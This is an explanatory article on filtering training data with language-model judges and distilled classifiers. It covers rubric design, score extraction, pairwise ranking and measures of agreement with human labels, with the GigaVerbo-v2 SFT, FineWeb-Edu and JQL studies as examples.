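# Scoring training data with language-model judges: grader bias, human calibration and distilled classifiers

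## Why and how language models grade training data

Developers use language-model judges to decide which texts to train an AI model on. The judge, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grades some of the candidate texts on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. A smaller, cheaper model, called a distilled classifier, learns to reproduce those grades and then scores the whole collection. The developer discards every text that scores below a chosen cut-off.

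Developers train language models on different kinds of text at different stages. In pretraining, a model starts with random parameters (its adjustable numbers) and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text that comes mostly from the web. FineWeb, an English corpus that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. To address this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example instructions, each paired with the response the model should give.

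Writing millions of such pairs by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have an existing language model write them. The resulting text, called synthetic data, is cheap but varies in quality. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the dangers of using it unchecked, including "model collapse", in which models lose skills after repeated training on generated text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes more everyday faults. While building a Portuguese training dataset, the researchers tried using two open models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, to write step-by-step reasoning. The models often lapsed into English, switched language halfway, or stopped without reaching a conclusion.

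Simple software can catch a switch of language or count repeated lines, but it cannot tell when a fluent, well-formatted answer has missed the point of the question. A person can, and a large language model often can too.

### Why the judge grades only a sample

Corrêa and colleagues' instruction dataset, GigaVerbo-v2 SFT, has about 4.1 million samples. At one minute per sample, one person would need about 68,000 hours to read them all, or 34 years of full-time work. The same group's web corpus, GigaVerbo-v2, has 372 million documents, which would take about 3,100 years at that pace.

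A large judge is much faster than a person but still needs too much computing time to grade a whole web corpus. Speeds that Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) measured for their own small annotation models in *propella-1* allow a rough estimate. Their model with 4 billion parameters processed about 50,000 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, a processor (GPU) common in AI work. At that speed, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take about 83,000 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's judge for FineWeb had 70 billion parameters, so if computing time grows in proportion to model size, grading everything with it would have taken around 1.5 million GPU-hours. Hugging Face instead ran a small classifier over the corpus, which took 6,000 GPU-hours.

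Saving compute is a weaker reason to use a classifier when there are only a few million instruction samples to grade. By the same estimate, grading all of GigaVerbo-v2 SFT with a 32-billion-parameter judge would take roughly a thousand hours on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The group had spent about 48,000 GPU-hours generating a separate synthetic corpus. At this size the classifier still saves compute, but a developer who distrusts it could grade every sample with the judge instead.

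Small language models have also made judges and classifiers harder to tell apart. Idahl and colleagues ran their 4-billion-parameter model on 3,936 A100s and annotated about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours; their public release covers more than three billion. They had trained the model on annotations from much larger LLMs, so it fills the role that a distilled classifier usually fills.

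### The chain from quality to trained model

Let x be one sample, either a web page or an instruction with its response. The procedure has five parts, each depending on the one before.

1. There is some quality q(x) that people care about, such as whether the response does what the instruction asked.
2. The judge, working from a written description of each grade (the rubric), gives the sample a score s(x).
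3. The classifier, trained on samples that the judge has graded, produces an estimate of that score, ŝ(x), for every sample in the collection.
4. The developer sets a cut-off c and applies the rule: keep x if ŝ(x) ≥ c.
5. A new model trains on the samples that the rule has kept.

Any of these links can fail while the others work. If the judge gives a 5 to a polished answer with a wrong date, a classifier that reproduces the judge perfectly will also give it a 5. If the judge is right but the classifier relies on length, short correct answers will get low estimates. Even if both are accurate, a cut-off set too high can remove nearly every example of some useful task. And even if each kept sample is good on its own, the collection may repeat the same few exercises thousands of times, so the new model learns little from it.

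Evidence about one link therefore does not carry over to another. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report, for example, evaluates its classifier on 45,000 held-out samples, treating the judge's scores as the truth. This test measures how closely ŝ(x) follows s(x), but it cannot show how closely s(x) follows q(x) because it includes no independent measure of q(x). To interpret a high accuracy figure for a quality filter, a reader first needs to know what the developers compared the filter's scores with.

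### One pass through the chain: GigaVerbo-v2 SFT

In March 2026, Corrêa and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bonn, described Tucano 2, a family of small open models for Portuguese, and GigaVerbo-v2 SFT, a dataset they built to train it. The dataset covers twelve kinds of task, from summarising and translating to writing code and answering questions about a supplied text. The group took prompts from public instruction datasets and translated the English ones into Portuguese. Models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family wrote the responses. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions did the simpler tasks, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did complex ones such as reasoning.

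Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then scored 500,000 randomly chosen interactions from 1 to 5 for instruction adherence, meaning how faithfully and completely the response followed the instruction. Some of the text it graded was therefore its own, and judges can favour text generated by themselves or by related models.

Next the group fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the scores. The judge gives only whole numbers, but this classifier's output is continuous, so a sample can score 3.4 or 4.7. The group removed everything below 3.5, which is halfway between a 3, for a response that only partly did the job, and a 4, for one that did it well with small slips. It then applied two more filters, one for overlap with benchmark tests and one for text in the wrong language. This left 4,089,089 samples, or about 2.15 billion tokens. Because that count comes after all three filters, we can't tell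 from it how much the cut-off removed by itself.

Corrêa and colleagues also used the estimates to select training data for their Instruct models, which are meant for ordinary chat. In the main text, they describe these models as trained on the full dataset, but in the appendix they describe keeping only samples that scored 4.5 or more, except in general instruction following, where they kept everything. The appendix is probably right, because the training mixture listed there has about 874 million tokens, and five passes over it come to 4.4 billion, close to the 4.5 billion training tokens the group lists for each Instruct model. Five passes over the full dataset would be more than 10 billion.

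The stricter cut-off fell very unevenly on the different tasks.

| Task | Tokens at 3.5 or above | Tokens at 4.5 or above | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a supplied text (retrieval) | 1,013 million | 2.2 million | 0.2% |
| Summarisation | 90 million | 0.29 million | 0.3% |
| Code | 84 million | 2.3 million | 3% |
| Structured output | 71 million | 35 million | 50% |
| Calling software tools | 29 million | 17.5 million | 61% |
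| Translation | 7.9 million | 5.7 million | 72% |

Retrieval made up almost half of the dataset at the lower cut-off and almost none of it at the higher one. The retrieval answers may have been mediocre, the judge may have rarely given top marks to such answers, even good ones, or the classifier's estimates for them may have clustered just under 4.5. These explanations call for different remedies, and the counts alone cannot distinguish them. Human labels on a few hundred retrieval samples would help considerably.

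### Instructions and web pages

Developers mostly use the procedure to grade instruction-response pairs for adherence, as in GigaVerbo-v2 SFT, and web documents for educational value before pretraining. Corrêa and colleagues also had the same judge score 700,000 documents from their web corpus, once for usefulness in primary and secondary teaching and once for toxicity. They then trained small Portuguese text classifiers on the scores. They chose this judge partly because its licence let them publish the annotations.

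q(x) is easier to define for instruction data than for web pages. A person can compare a response with its instruction and judge whether it does what was asked, though people will disagree about borderline cases. A web page is useful if it leads to a better model at the end of pretraining, which nobody can see by looking at the page. Hugging Face says in its report that "high quality" is poorly defined for pretraining data and that direct human observation cannot always detect it. Its developers judged their filters by training small models on the filtered text and testing them.

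Educational value is thus a stand-in for usefulness in pretraining, and developers decide what counts as educational. Hugging Face directed its judge towards grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the scores would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Comparing a judge's scores with human labels can show whether it recognises school-level material, but not whether such material makes a good pretraining corpus.

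Developers also act on the scores differently. Examples with low estimated scores were removed from the instruction dataset. In the web corpus, Corrêa and colleagues kept documents of low educational value with their scores attached, which lets a developer revise a bad cut-off afterwards. They later selected documents scoring 3 or above for the first stage of pretraining one model, and 4 or above for the following stages. They moved the most toxic documents, about 2.9 million, into a separate subset, however.

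The meaning of a cut-off score also depends on the judge, rubric and corpus, so it differs between projects. Hugging Face's cut-off of 3 removed 92% of its corpus, whereas 37% of the tokens in the finished Portuguese corpus score 3 or higher. The two projects used different judges, one scale started at 0 and the other at 1, and much of the Portuguese text came from collections that others had already cleaned.

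### History

Researchers developed the method in 2023. A Microsoft team building phi-1, a small model for writing Python, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label about 100,000 code samples by their educational value for someone learning to program. The team trained a classifier on the labels and used it to filter a much larger pool of code, as described in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. AlpaGasus, from the same year, applied grading to instruction data. ChatGPT scored the 52,000 instruction-response pairs in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5, and the researchers trained only on the 9,000 or so that scored at least 4.5. AlpaGasus needed no classifier because the dataset was small enough for ChatGPT to grade every pair.

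FineWeb-Edu made the full procedure standard in 2024. The developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already filtered their web data with similar methods but had not released their classifiers or the filtered text. Hugging Face released both for FineWeb-Edu. It used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to grade 500,000 samples from FineWeb on a scale of 0 to 5, after also trying two Mixtral models and a panel of all three and finding Llama alone the most reliable. It then trained a small classifier to predict the scores, and a cut-off at 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. Idahl and colleagues describe this pipeline as the dominant approach to model-based filtering since then, but they object to its reliance on a single number. A legal analysis may be carefully reasoned and still score poorly as teaching material, while a page that scores well may be out of date or slanted by commercial interests. They instead annotate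 18 properties of each document. Language models still produce these annotations, and Idahl and colleagues tested their own models against the output of another one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

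## How a judge turns a sample into a number

In a grading call, the developer's software sends a language-model judge a single request containing the instructions and one sample, then looks for a number in the reply. Corrêa and colleagues published the prompt they used for GigaVerbo-v2 SFT, so a reader can follow the whole call.

### One grading call

Chat models accept a system prompt, a block of instructions that applies to everything after it. Developers often use it to describe the judge's job. The GigaVerbo prompt, for example, opens with instructions to evaluate assistant responses and reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

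Then comes the rubric. In English, its five levels are roughly these:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The response is irrelevant, incoherent, indecent or harmful, changes language for no reason, or ignores the instruction. This level also covers impossible or malformed requests. |
| 2 | The assistant tried, but misunderstood the main intention or gave an incomplete or unhelpful answer. |
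| 3 | The response does part of the job, with errors, omissions or too little clarity or depth. |
| 4 | The response follows the instruction well, with small inaccuracies or omissions. |
| 5 | The response follows the instruction fully and precisely, and is complete, correct and well formatted. |

Corrêa and colleagues added rules for special cases. When a response includes a marked passage of step-by-step reasoning, the judge should grade only what comes after it. The judge should also check that any calls to software tools were appropriate, that any change of language had a reason, and that the assistant was open about its limitations.

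The output format and the sample itself come last. Developers often limit the length of the sample. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a project on German web text, cut each document to 4,096 tokens, and *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a system for grading web text, set its limit at 2,048. Cutting a web page usually has little effect on its score, because the opening is a fair guide to the rest. Instruction samples are affected more, because a response with its ending cut off looks incomplete, and incomplete answers score 2 or 3 on the GigaVerbo rubric.

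The judge's reply should contain a whole-number score and a brief reason. Software then extracts the score, and mundane errors at this step can change the data. Corrêa and colleagues ask for valid JSON but show the judge an example with single quotation marks, where JSON requires double ones. If the judge copies the example exactly, a standard JSON parser will reject the reply, so the software needs a parser that also accepts single quotation marks.

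Many model providers let a developer impose a schema, which blocks any output that doesn't fit the required format, but its enforcement needs checking. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of rubric wording, one Google model failed a format check, and the researchers later found that the provider's batch service had not enforced the schema. They had also capped a Claude Opus judge's output at 64 tokens. Its reasoning used up the limit and cut off the scores, so they raised the cap to 512.

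The software also needs a rule for missing scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the evaluation software recorded each failed request to a DeepSeek judge as a verdict of "unmet", so technical faults counted as bad grades. Dropping failed calls is safer but can skew the sample. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a judge graded responses to prompts that draw out toxic text, and its own safety guardrails often stopped it from returning an instruction-following score. A developer who drops such cases trains the classifier on too few of the toxic samples it needs to recognise.

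### What the adherence score mixes together

The GigaVerbo score is called adherence, but its levels refer to at least six qualities: relevance, safety, choice of language, completeness, correctness and formatting. A harmful answer gets a 1, and so does a harmless one that switches to English for no reason, so the score alone doesn't show which fault the judge found.

Level 1 also covers impossible requests, where the fault is in the instruction, not the response. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's lottery numbers and the assistant explains that nobody can know them. The response could get a 1 because the request is impossible, or a high score because the assistant was open about its limitations.

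Correctness causes trouble more often because it comes up in ordinary samples. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of how Brazil became independent, written for a ten-year-old in exactly three sentences and including the date. The response describes Prince Pedro's declaration beside the Ipiranga brook in three clear, simple sentences, and dates it to 7 September 1889. Brazil declared independence in 1822 and became a republic in 1889. The response follows every instruction about content, length, audience and language but contains a factual error.

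Level 5 requires a correct response, so a strict judge would rule out a 5. Level 4 allows small inaccuracies, and one wrong number in three sentences might count as small. But the user asked for the date, and the answer is 67 years out, so a judge could decide that the response only partly meets the request and give it a 3. A judge who thinks a history answer with the wrong date is of little use could even defend a 2. At GigaVerbo's cut-off of 3.5, a 4 keeps the sample and a 3 removes it. The rubric doesn't define a small inaccuracy, so the judge has to decide what counts as one, and may decide differently for the next sample.

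*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task accuracy, which is whether the content is right, from compliance, which is whether the response obeys requirements such as length and style. By these definitions, the answer about Brazil is compliant but inaccurate. The distinction is hard to maintain, though, because the paper's own list of requirements for a compliant text includes accurate product names and figures.

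A developer could settle the Brazil case by adding a sentence to the rubric, for example that a false statement about something the user asked for caps the score at 3. This would be stricter than some uses need, but the human raters and the judge would apply the same rule.

### Levels, points and separate scores

GigaVerbo's judge reads five descriptions and chooses the one that fits best. FineWeb-Edu's judge instead awards up to five points and adds them up. Hugging Face tried several prompt formats with Llama 3 and found that this additive format worked best. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that it lets the judge consider each criterion and build the score step by step, which the judge cannot do when it has to assign a category directly.

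A page earns one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even alongside advertisements. It earns a second if it covers matters relevant to education, even if it doesn't closely match educational standards. It earns a third for introducing key ideas from school curricula, a fourth for being clearly written and highly useful at grade-school level, and a fifth for being outstanding teaching material. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reused these criteria, adding only information about the page's language.

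Read literally, the points cannot simply be added, because a page that closely matches educational standards fails the condition for the second point, which is for pages that do not. In practice each point describes a better page than the one before, so the list works much like a set of described levels. Corrêa and colleagues turned it into such a set in their prompt for grading web pages, where the judge picks a single level and levels 3 to 5 closely follow the wording of FineWeb-Edu's last three points. They kept Hugging Face's criteria but dropped the additive format, which Hugging Face had found to work best with Llama 3, though that result may not hold for Qwen2.5.

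Adding points makes more sense when each one rewards something different. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) rewrote the FineWeb-Edu prompt to give separate points for qualities including relevance, coherence, readability and good explanation. The total is then harder to interpret, because five yes-or-no points can add up to 3 in ten different ways. A readable, well-organised page with little to teach may score as high as a valuable but difficult one.

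A developer who uses a scale from 1 to 10 to get finer distinctions has to describe ten levels or leave the difference between a 6 and a 7 up to the judge. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared score ranges and found that the best choice depended on the combination of judge and dataset. A longer scale is therefore worth testing on the data at hand.

A judge can also give each quality its own score. In *LuxIT*, Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) built an instruction dataset in Luxembourgish and asked GPT-5-mini to grade 245,624 samples from 1 to 3 on each of language quality, factual accuracy, instruction adherence and helpfulness. They kept a sample only if all four scores were at least 2. Under this rule, the Brazil answer could get a 3 for adherence and still be removed because it got a 1 for accuracy.

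Valline and colleagues removed 18,117 samples. The judge gave 11,745 samples the lowest score for factual accuracy, but only 1,039 the lowest score for adherence. A filter on adherence alone, with the same cut-off, would have kept at least 94% of the samples they removed. Some of the removals were probably mistakes, because three native speakers who checked 100 samples rated accuracy higher than the judge did.

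A developer who uses several scores also has to choose how to combine them. Valline and colleagues reject a sample if any one score is bad. If the scores are averaged instead, a sample with one bad score can still pass. With a 1 for accuracy and 3 for everything else, the Brazil answer averages 2.5 and passes a cut-off of 2.

Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, used a weighted sum and chose the weights by experiment. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct grade 500,000 texts on additive five-point scales for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and trained a classifier for each. They combined these four scores with 21 existing measures, such as word counts and earlier quality classifiers. The total for a text x is

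Q(x) = Σ wⱼ · Qⱼ(x)

where Qⱼ(x) is its score on measure j and wⱼ is the weight of that measure. To find good weights, they:

1. drew many random sets of weights and used each set to select training data;
2. trained a small model on each selection and measured how well it predicted held-out text;
3. fitted a regression model that predicts this result from the weights;
4. searched a much larger number of possible weights for those with the best predicted result.

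The weights therefore come from the effect on trained models, not from anyone's opinion of which qualities matter most. But the method requires training hundreds of small models, and a high score on one measure can still make up for a low score on another.

Peng and colleagues used a language model to suggest the criteria for DataMan. They gave GPT-4 texts that were unusually easy or unusually hard for a language model to predict, asked it to explain why, and turned the explanations into 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence and originality. GPT-4 then graded 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, added an overall score, and assigned each document to one of 15 subject areas. This cost $13,858, or about 39 cents a document. In their training experiments, the best model came from documents chosen only for an overall score of 5, though having the judge grade the 13 criteria as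 well may have improved that score.

### Choosing between two texts

Judges may be better at comparing two texts than at grading one. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ten documents that they had ranked by writing style. GPT-3.5-turbo graded each document from 1 to 10 and, separately, chose the better-written document in every possible pair. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with their own using Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 (every pair in the opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order). The pairwise choices scored 0.79 and the single grades 0.61, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 40 and 36 of the 45 pairs in the researchers' order. The test was small and the model is now old. The comparisons also had an advantage because the judge considered each document nine times instead of once.

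To use such choices in a filter, a developer has to convert them into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gives each text a score s so that the probability of choosing text B over text A is

P(B over A) = σ(s_B − s_A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A text that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points ahead wins 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used the model to rank arguments on debate topics, after settling each pair by a majority vote among a language model's answers. Its corpus had 1,271 arguments and 13,952 pairs, so each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons on average.

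Wettig and colleagues had far more texts and used far fewer comparisons for each. They drew 250,000 pairs from 500,000 web documents, or about one pair per document. They put each pair to the judge several times in both orders, because the position of a text can sway the choice, and averaged the answers to get p, the judge's preference for B. They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to score a text on its own by minimising

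−p · log σ(s_B − s_A) − (1 − p) · log σ(s_A − s_B)

This quantity is smallest when the gap between the two scores implies the same preference that the judge showed.

Peng and colleagues considered pairwise comparison for DataMan but chose to grade each document on its own. One reason was the computation required, since comparing N documents takes N(N − 1) comparisons, with 40 predictions for each. QuRating needed far fewer comparisons because it used only half as many pairs as documents, but the repeated predictions do make each comparison take a lot of computation. Peng and colleagues also argued that a developer wants to keep every acceptable document, even when the differences between them are too small for a judge to rank.

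Bradley–Terry scores are poorly suited to setting a fixed quality cutoff. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and so the probabilities, unchanged. The scores can therefore rank texts, but no particular value means "good enough". A developer can instead keep a fixed share from the top or, as Wettig and colleagues did, draw texts at random with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is a text's score and a larger τ lets in more low-scoring texts.

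Comparisons are also awkward for instruction data. Most datasets have only one response to each instruction, so the judge would have to decide whether, say, a translation follows its instruction better than a computer program follows its own. Grading each response separately against a rubric is a more natural way to score adherence.

### Reading the number

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At the place where the score belongs, some probability goes to 1, some to 2, and so on. The software can take the most probable digit and ignore the rest, or it can calculate the probability-weighted mean

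s̄ = Σ k · p(k)

where k runs from 1 to 5 and p(k) is the probability of the digit k, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. The two can disagree about whether to keep a sample:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most probable digit | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 4 | 3.15 |
| Sample B | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.85 |

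At a cut-off of 3.5, the most probable digit keeps A and discards B. The weighted mean keeps B and discards A.

Corrêa and colleagues ran their judge with Qwen2.5's default settings, which make the choice of each token partly random. A digit drawn at random from the probabilities for sample A would be a 4 in 45% of runs and lower in the other 55%. If the software records one drawn digit, the same sample can pass or fail by chance.

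The evidence favours the mean over the most probable digit. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, and Liu and colleagues also found that scores based on the probabilities usually did better. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) offers an explanation for judges that answer yes or no. A judge writes "yes" whether it gives that verdict a probability of 55% or 95%, so the written verdicts tie and most of the information about which answer is better is lost.

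To calculate the mean, the developer needs the token probabilities. One commercial service covered in *Auditing the Judge* returns them for only the 20 most probable tokens. That is usually enough to cover five digits, though the software has to recognise variants such as a digit with a space before it. Developers who run an open model themselves, as Corrêa and colleagues did, can read all the probabilities.

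The mean can also hide a split in the judge's probabilities. A judge that divides its probability evenly between 1 and 5 gets a mean of 3, the same as one that puts all its probability on 3. Taking the mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which a rubric's descriptions do not guarantee.

### Reasons before or after the score

A language model writes from left to right, so a score can depend on a written reason only if the reason comes first. In the GigaVerbo format, the judge writes the score first, so the reason can only justify a score already given. Corrêa and colleagues still used the reasons to train a second small model that produces a score with an explanation.

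Recent results mostly favor asking a judge for the score before the reasons, although asking for the reasons first fits Hugging Face's account of why building a score step by step helps. In June 2026, Macocco and colleagues described an experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter judge, OLMo2, graded short texts from 0 to 2. The prompts they adapted had asked for an explanation and then a score. When they asked for the score first, the judge agreed more closely with human labels, and its output fell from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10. Over 500,000 samples, that would save about 70 million tokens. A developer who wants a reason after every score, as in GigaVerbo, would not get this saving, because it depends on leaving out the explanation.

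*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a similar result. With the weighted mean, judges that scored without first writing out their reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. A likely explanation is that writing out reasons commits the judge to one verdict. After the judge has written that an answer leaves out the date, nearly all the probability may go to a single digit, so the weighted mean barely differs from that digit.

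These findings may not carry over to harder samples. Macocco and colleagues graded texts of at most 100 tokens, and they assessed instruction-following mainly by whether a text was on the requested topic. A judge can often determine that without reasoning first, but it probably needs to work through the steps of a long calculation or a computer program before scoring it.

Many newer judges also reason before they write the visible reply, so asking for the score first no longer ensures that it comes before the reasoning. All three language-model judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* produced reasoning tokens in the main runs, even though the required output was a short structured verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* started every judge at the lowest reasoning setting its provider supported, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*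 switched reasoning off where possible. Reproducing scores from such models requires knowing the reasoning setting as well as the prompt.

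## Measuring agreement with human labels

To measure how closely a judge's scores s(x) follow the quality q(x) that people care about, a developer has people grade some of the same samples under the same rubric and compares the two sets of scores. Many metrics can summarize this comparison, and they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

### Agreement on what to keep

A filter ends in a yes-or-no decision, so the simplest approach is to apply the cut-off to both sets of scores and compare the decisions. Suppose a person and a judge each go through 1,000 samples, and each keeps 950:

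| | Judge keeps | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person keeps | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Person rejects | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Raw agreement is the share of samples on which the judge and the person make the same decision, here (910 + 10) / 1,000, or 92%. It can be high even when the judge misses most of the samples the person rejected. In this case the judge kept 40 of those 50, and a judge that kept every sample would have agreed with the person on 95%.

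Precision, recall and F1 treat the person's decisions as correct:

precision = samples both keep / samples the judge keeps = 910 / 950 = 0.958

recall = samples both keep / samples the person keeps = 910 / 950 = 0.958

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.958

None of these formulas includes the samples that both the judge and the humans reject, so a judge that keeps everything still scores well. Its F1 is 0.974, higher than that of the judge in the table. It helps to calculate F1 for the rejected samples too, which gives 0.20 for the judge in the table and 0 for the judge that keeps everything. The average of the two F1 values, called macro F1, is 0.58 for the judge in the table and 0.49 for the judge that keeps everything.

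Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same share of samples but chose them at random. Two raters who each keep 95% at random agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of samples. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that keeps everything has a kappa of exactly 0.

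Kappa depends on the base rate, the share of samples that are good. A judge that accepts 90% of good samples (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of bad ones (its specificity) has a kappa of 0.80 if half the samples are good. If 95% are good, its kappa is 0.43, although the judge is no worse at recognising either kind. Kappas from datasets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly bad samples accepted or good ones rejected.

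Sensitivity and specificity separate those two errors, but measuring specificity takes enough bad samples. If 95% of a collection is good, a random 100 samples will include about five bad ones, and changing the judge's decision on one of them will move the specificity estimate by about 20 percentage points. A developer can label more low-scoring samples to find more bad ones, but then the raw agreement and kappa for the labelled set no longer describe the collection.

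### Agreement on the whole scale

Once the scores have become decisions, a judge that gives a 1 where a person gives a 5 looks no worse than one that gives a 3. Quadratically weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij · o_ij / Σ w_ij · e_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)²

Here o_ij is the share of samples that the person scored i and the judge scored j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as much as one between 3 and 4, even though only the one between 3 and 4 affects whether a cut-off of 3.5 keeps the sample.

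Krippendorff's alpha compares two averages:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two scores for the same sample, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole pool. For numerical scores, the disagreement can be the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits a project where twenty people each label part of the data. But it describes the group, so a low alpha doesn't show whether one rater is the cause. Like kappa, it can be low when nearly every sample gets the same score.

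Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. It replaces each person's score and each judge's score with its rank, gives tied samples their average rank, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a sample's two ranks and n is the number of samples. A value of 1 means that the judge puts the samples in exactly the person's order.

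A judge can rank samples in the same order as a person and still select the wrong ones. Suppose a person grades 100 samples, giving scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 samples each, and a judge scores every sample one point higher.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement on the score | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa on the five scores | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.67 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 |
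| Spearman correlation | 1.00 |

At a cut-off of 3.5, the person keeps 25 samples and the judge keeps 50, including every sample that the person gave a 3. The judge's recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. A developer who knows about the shift can easily correct for it by raising the judge's cut-off to 4.5 or keeping the judge's top quarter. Either rule selects exactly the samples the person would have kept. But the developer cannot discover the shift from the Spearman correlation.

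### JQL: twelve judges and 511 documents

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) made one of the more thorough comparisons with human labels for a data filter in *Judging Quality Across Languages*. Before choosing a judge for JQL, their filter for web pages in 35 European languages, they had people grade 511 English documents for educational value.

Ali and colleagues took documents that Hugging Face's judge had scored for FineWeb-Edu, 100 at each score from 0 to 4 and all 11 available at score 5. Fifteen people from their own lab, including some of the researchers, graded the documents using Hugging Face's prompt as guidelines, with three people grading each document independently. Twelve of the fifteen had degrees in computing, so they may not have graded material for schoolchildren as teachers would. In a pilot, some annotators had partly misunderstood the task despite the written guidelines,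 so the researchers added a training session. They took the majority score for each document, or the average if all three scores differed.

At least two of the three people gave the same score to 78.5% of the documents, and all three scores were within two points of each other on 86%. Ali and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, but neither figure is adjusted for chance agreement. If three people scored at random with the same mix of scores as the final labels, at least two would agree on about 62% of documents. Two points is also a wide gap on this scale, since a 2 and a 4 fall on opposite sides of FineWeb-Edu's cut-off of 3.

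The people were also much stricter than Hugging Face's judge, which gave 211 of these documents a 3 or more. Only 119 scored that high by the human labels, so at least 92 of the 211 documents that FineWeb-Edu's cut-off would keep (44%) fall short by the human standard. This share doesn't apply to FineWeb as a whole, because the sample had a fixed number of documents from each level.

To test judges in other languages, the researchers translated the documents with DeepL and GPT-4o and carried over the English labels. Native speakers of six languages checked 42 translations each and found between 88% and 98% of them to be fine or to have only minor problems. The researchers then gave twelve open models the English prompt, took three scores per document from each, and combined them as they had for the people. These are the averages over the 35 languages:

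| Judge | Spearman correlation | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.699 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.684 | 0.301 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.682 | 0.237 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.680 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.257 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.645 | 0.258 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.640 | 0.207 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.630 | 0.307 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.626 | 0.125 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.617 | 0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.588 | 0.233 |
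| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.462 | 0.111 |

Larger models were not reliably better at ranking documents. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did better than the 27-billion version, and Qwen's 32-billion model did better than its 72-billion one. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was clearly the worst, and it failed to give a valid score for about half the documents.

Gemma-3-27B had the best Spearman correlation but one of the worst macro F1 scores. The published confusion matrices show that its scores on the English documents tended to be one level too high, which lowers F1 more than it lowers rank correlation. But macro F1 is also a flawed measure here, because it gives each of the six levels equal weight and people gave only two documents a 5, so a sixth of the score depends on those two documents.

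Ali and colleagues chose Spearman correlation as their main measure because they wanted to find the best documents, regardless of the absolute scores a judge gave. They picked the best judge from each of three model families, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-3.1-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, and used all three to score about 14 million documents. They then trained small classifiers on each judge's scores. Their filter keeps a document only if the classifiers for all three judges place it above a chosen percentile, such as the 70th. Using percentiles removes the effect of a constant shift in scores, so a judge that gives higher scores overall does not let more documents through.

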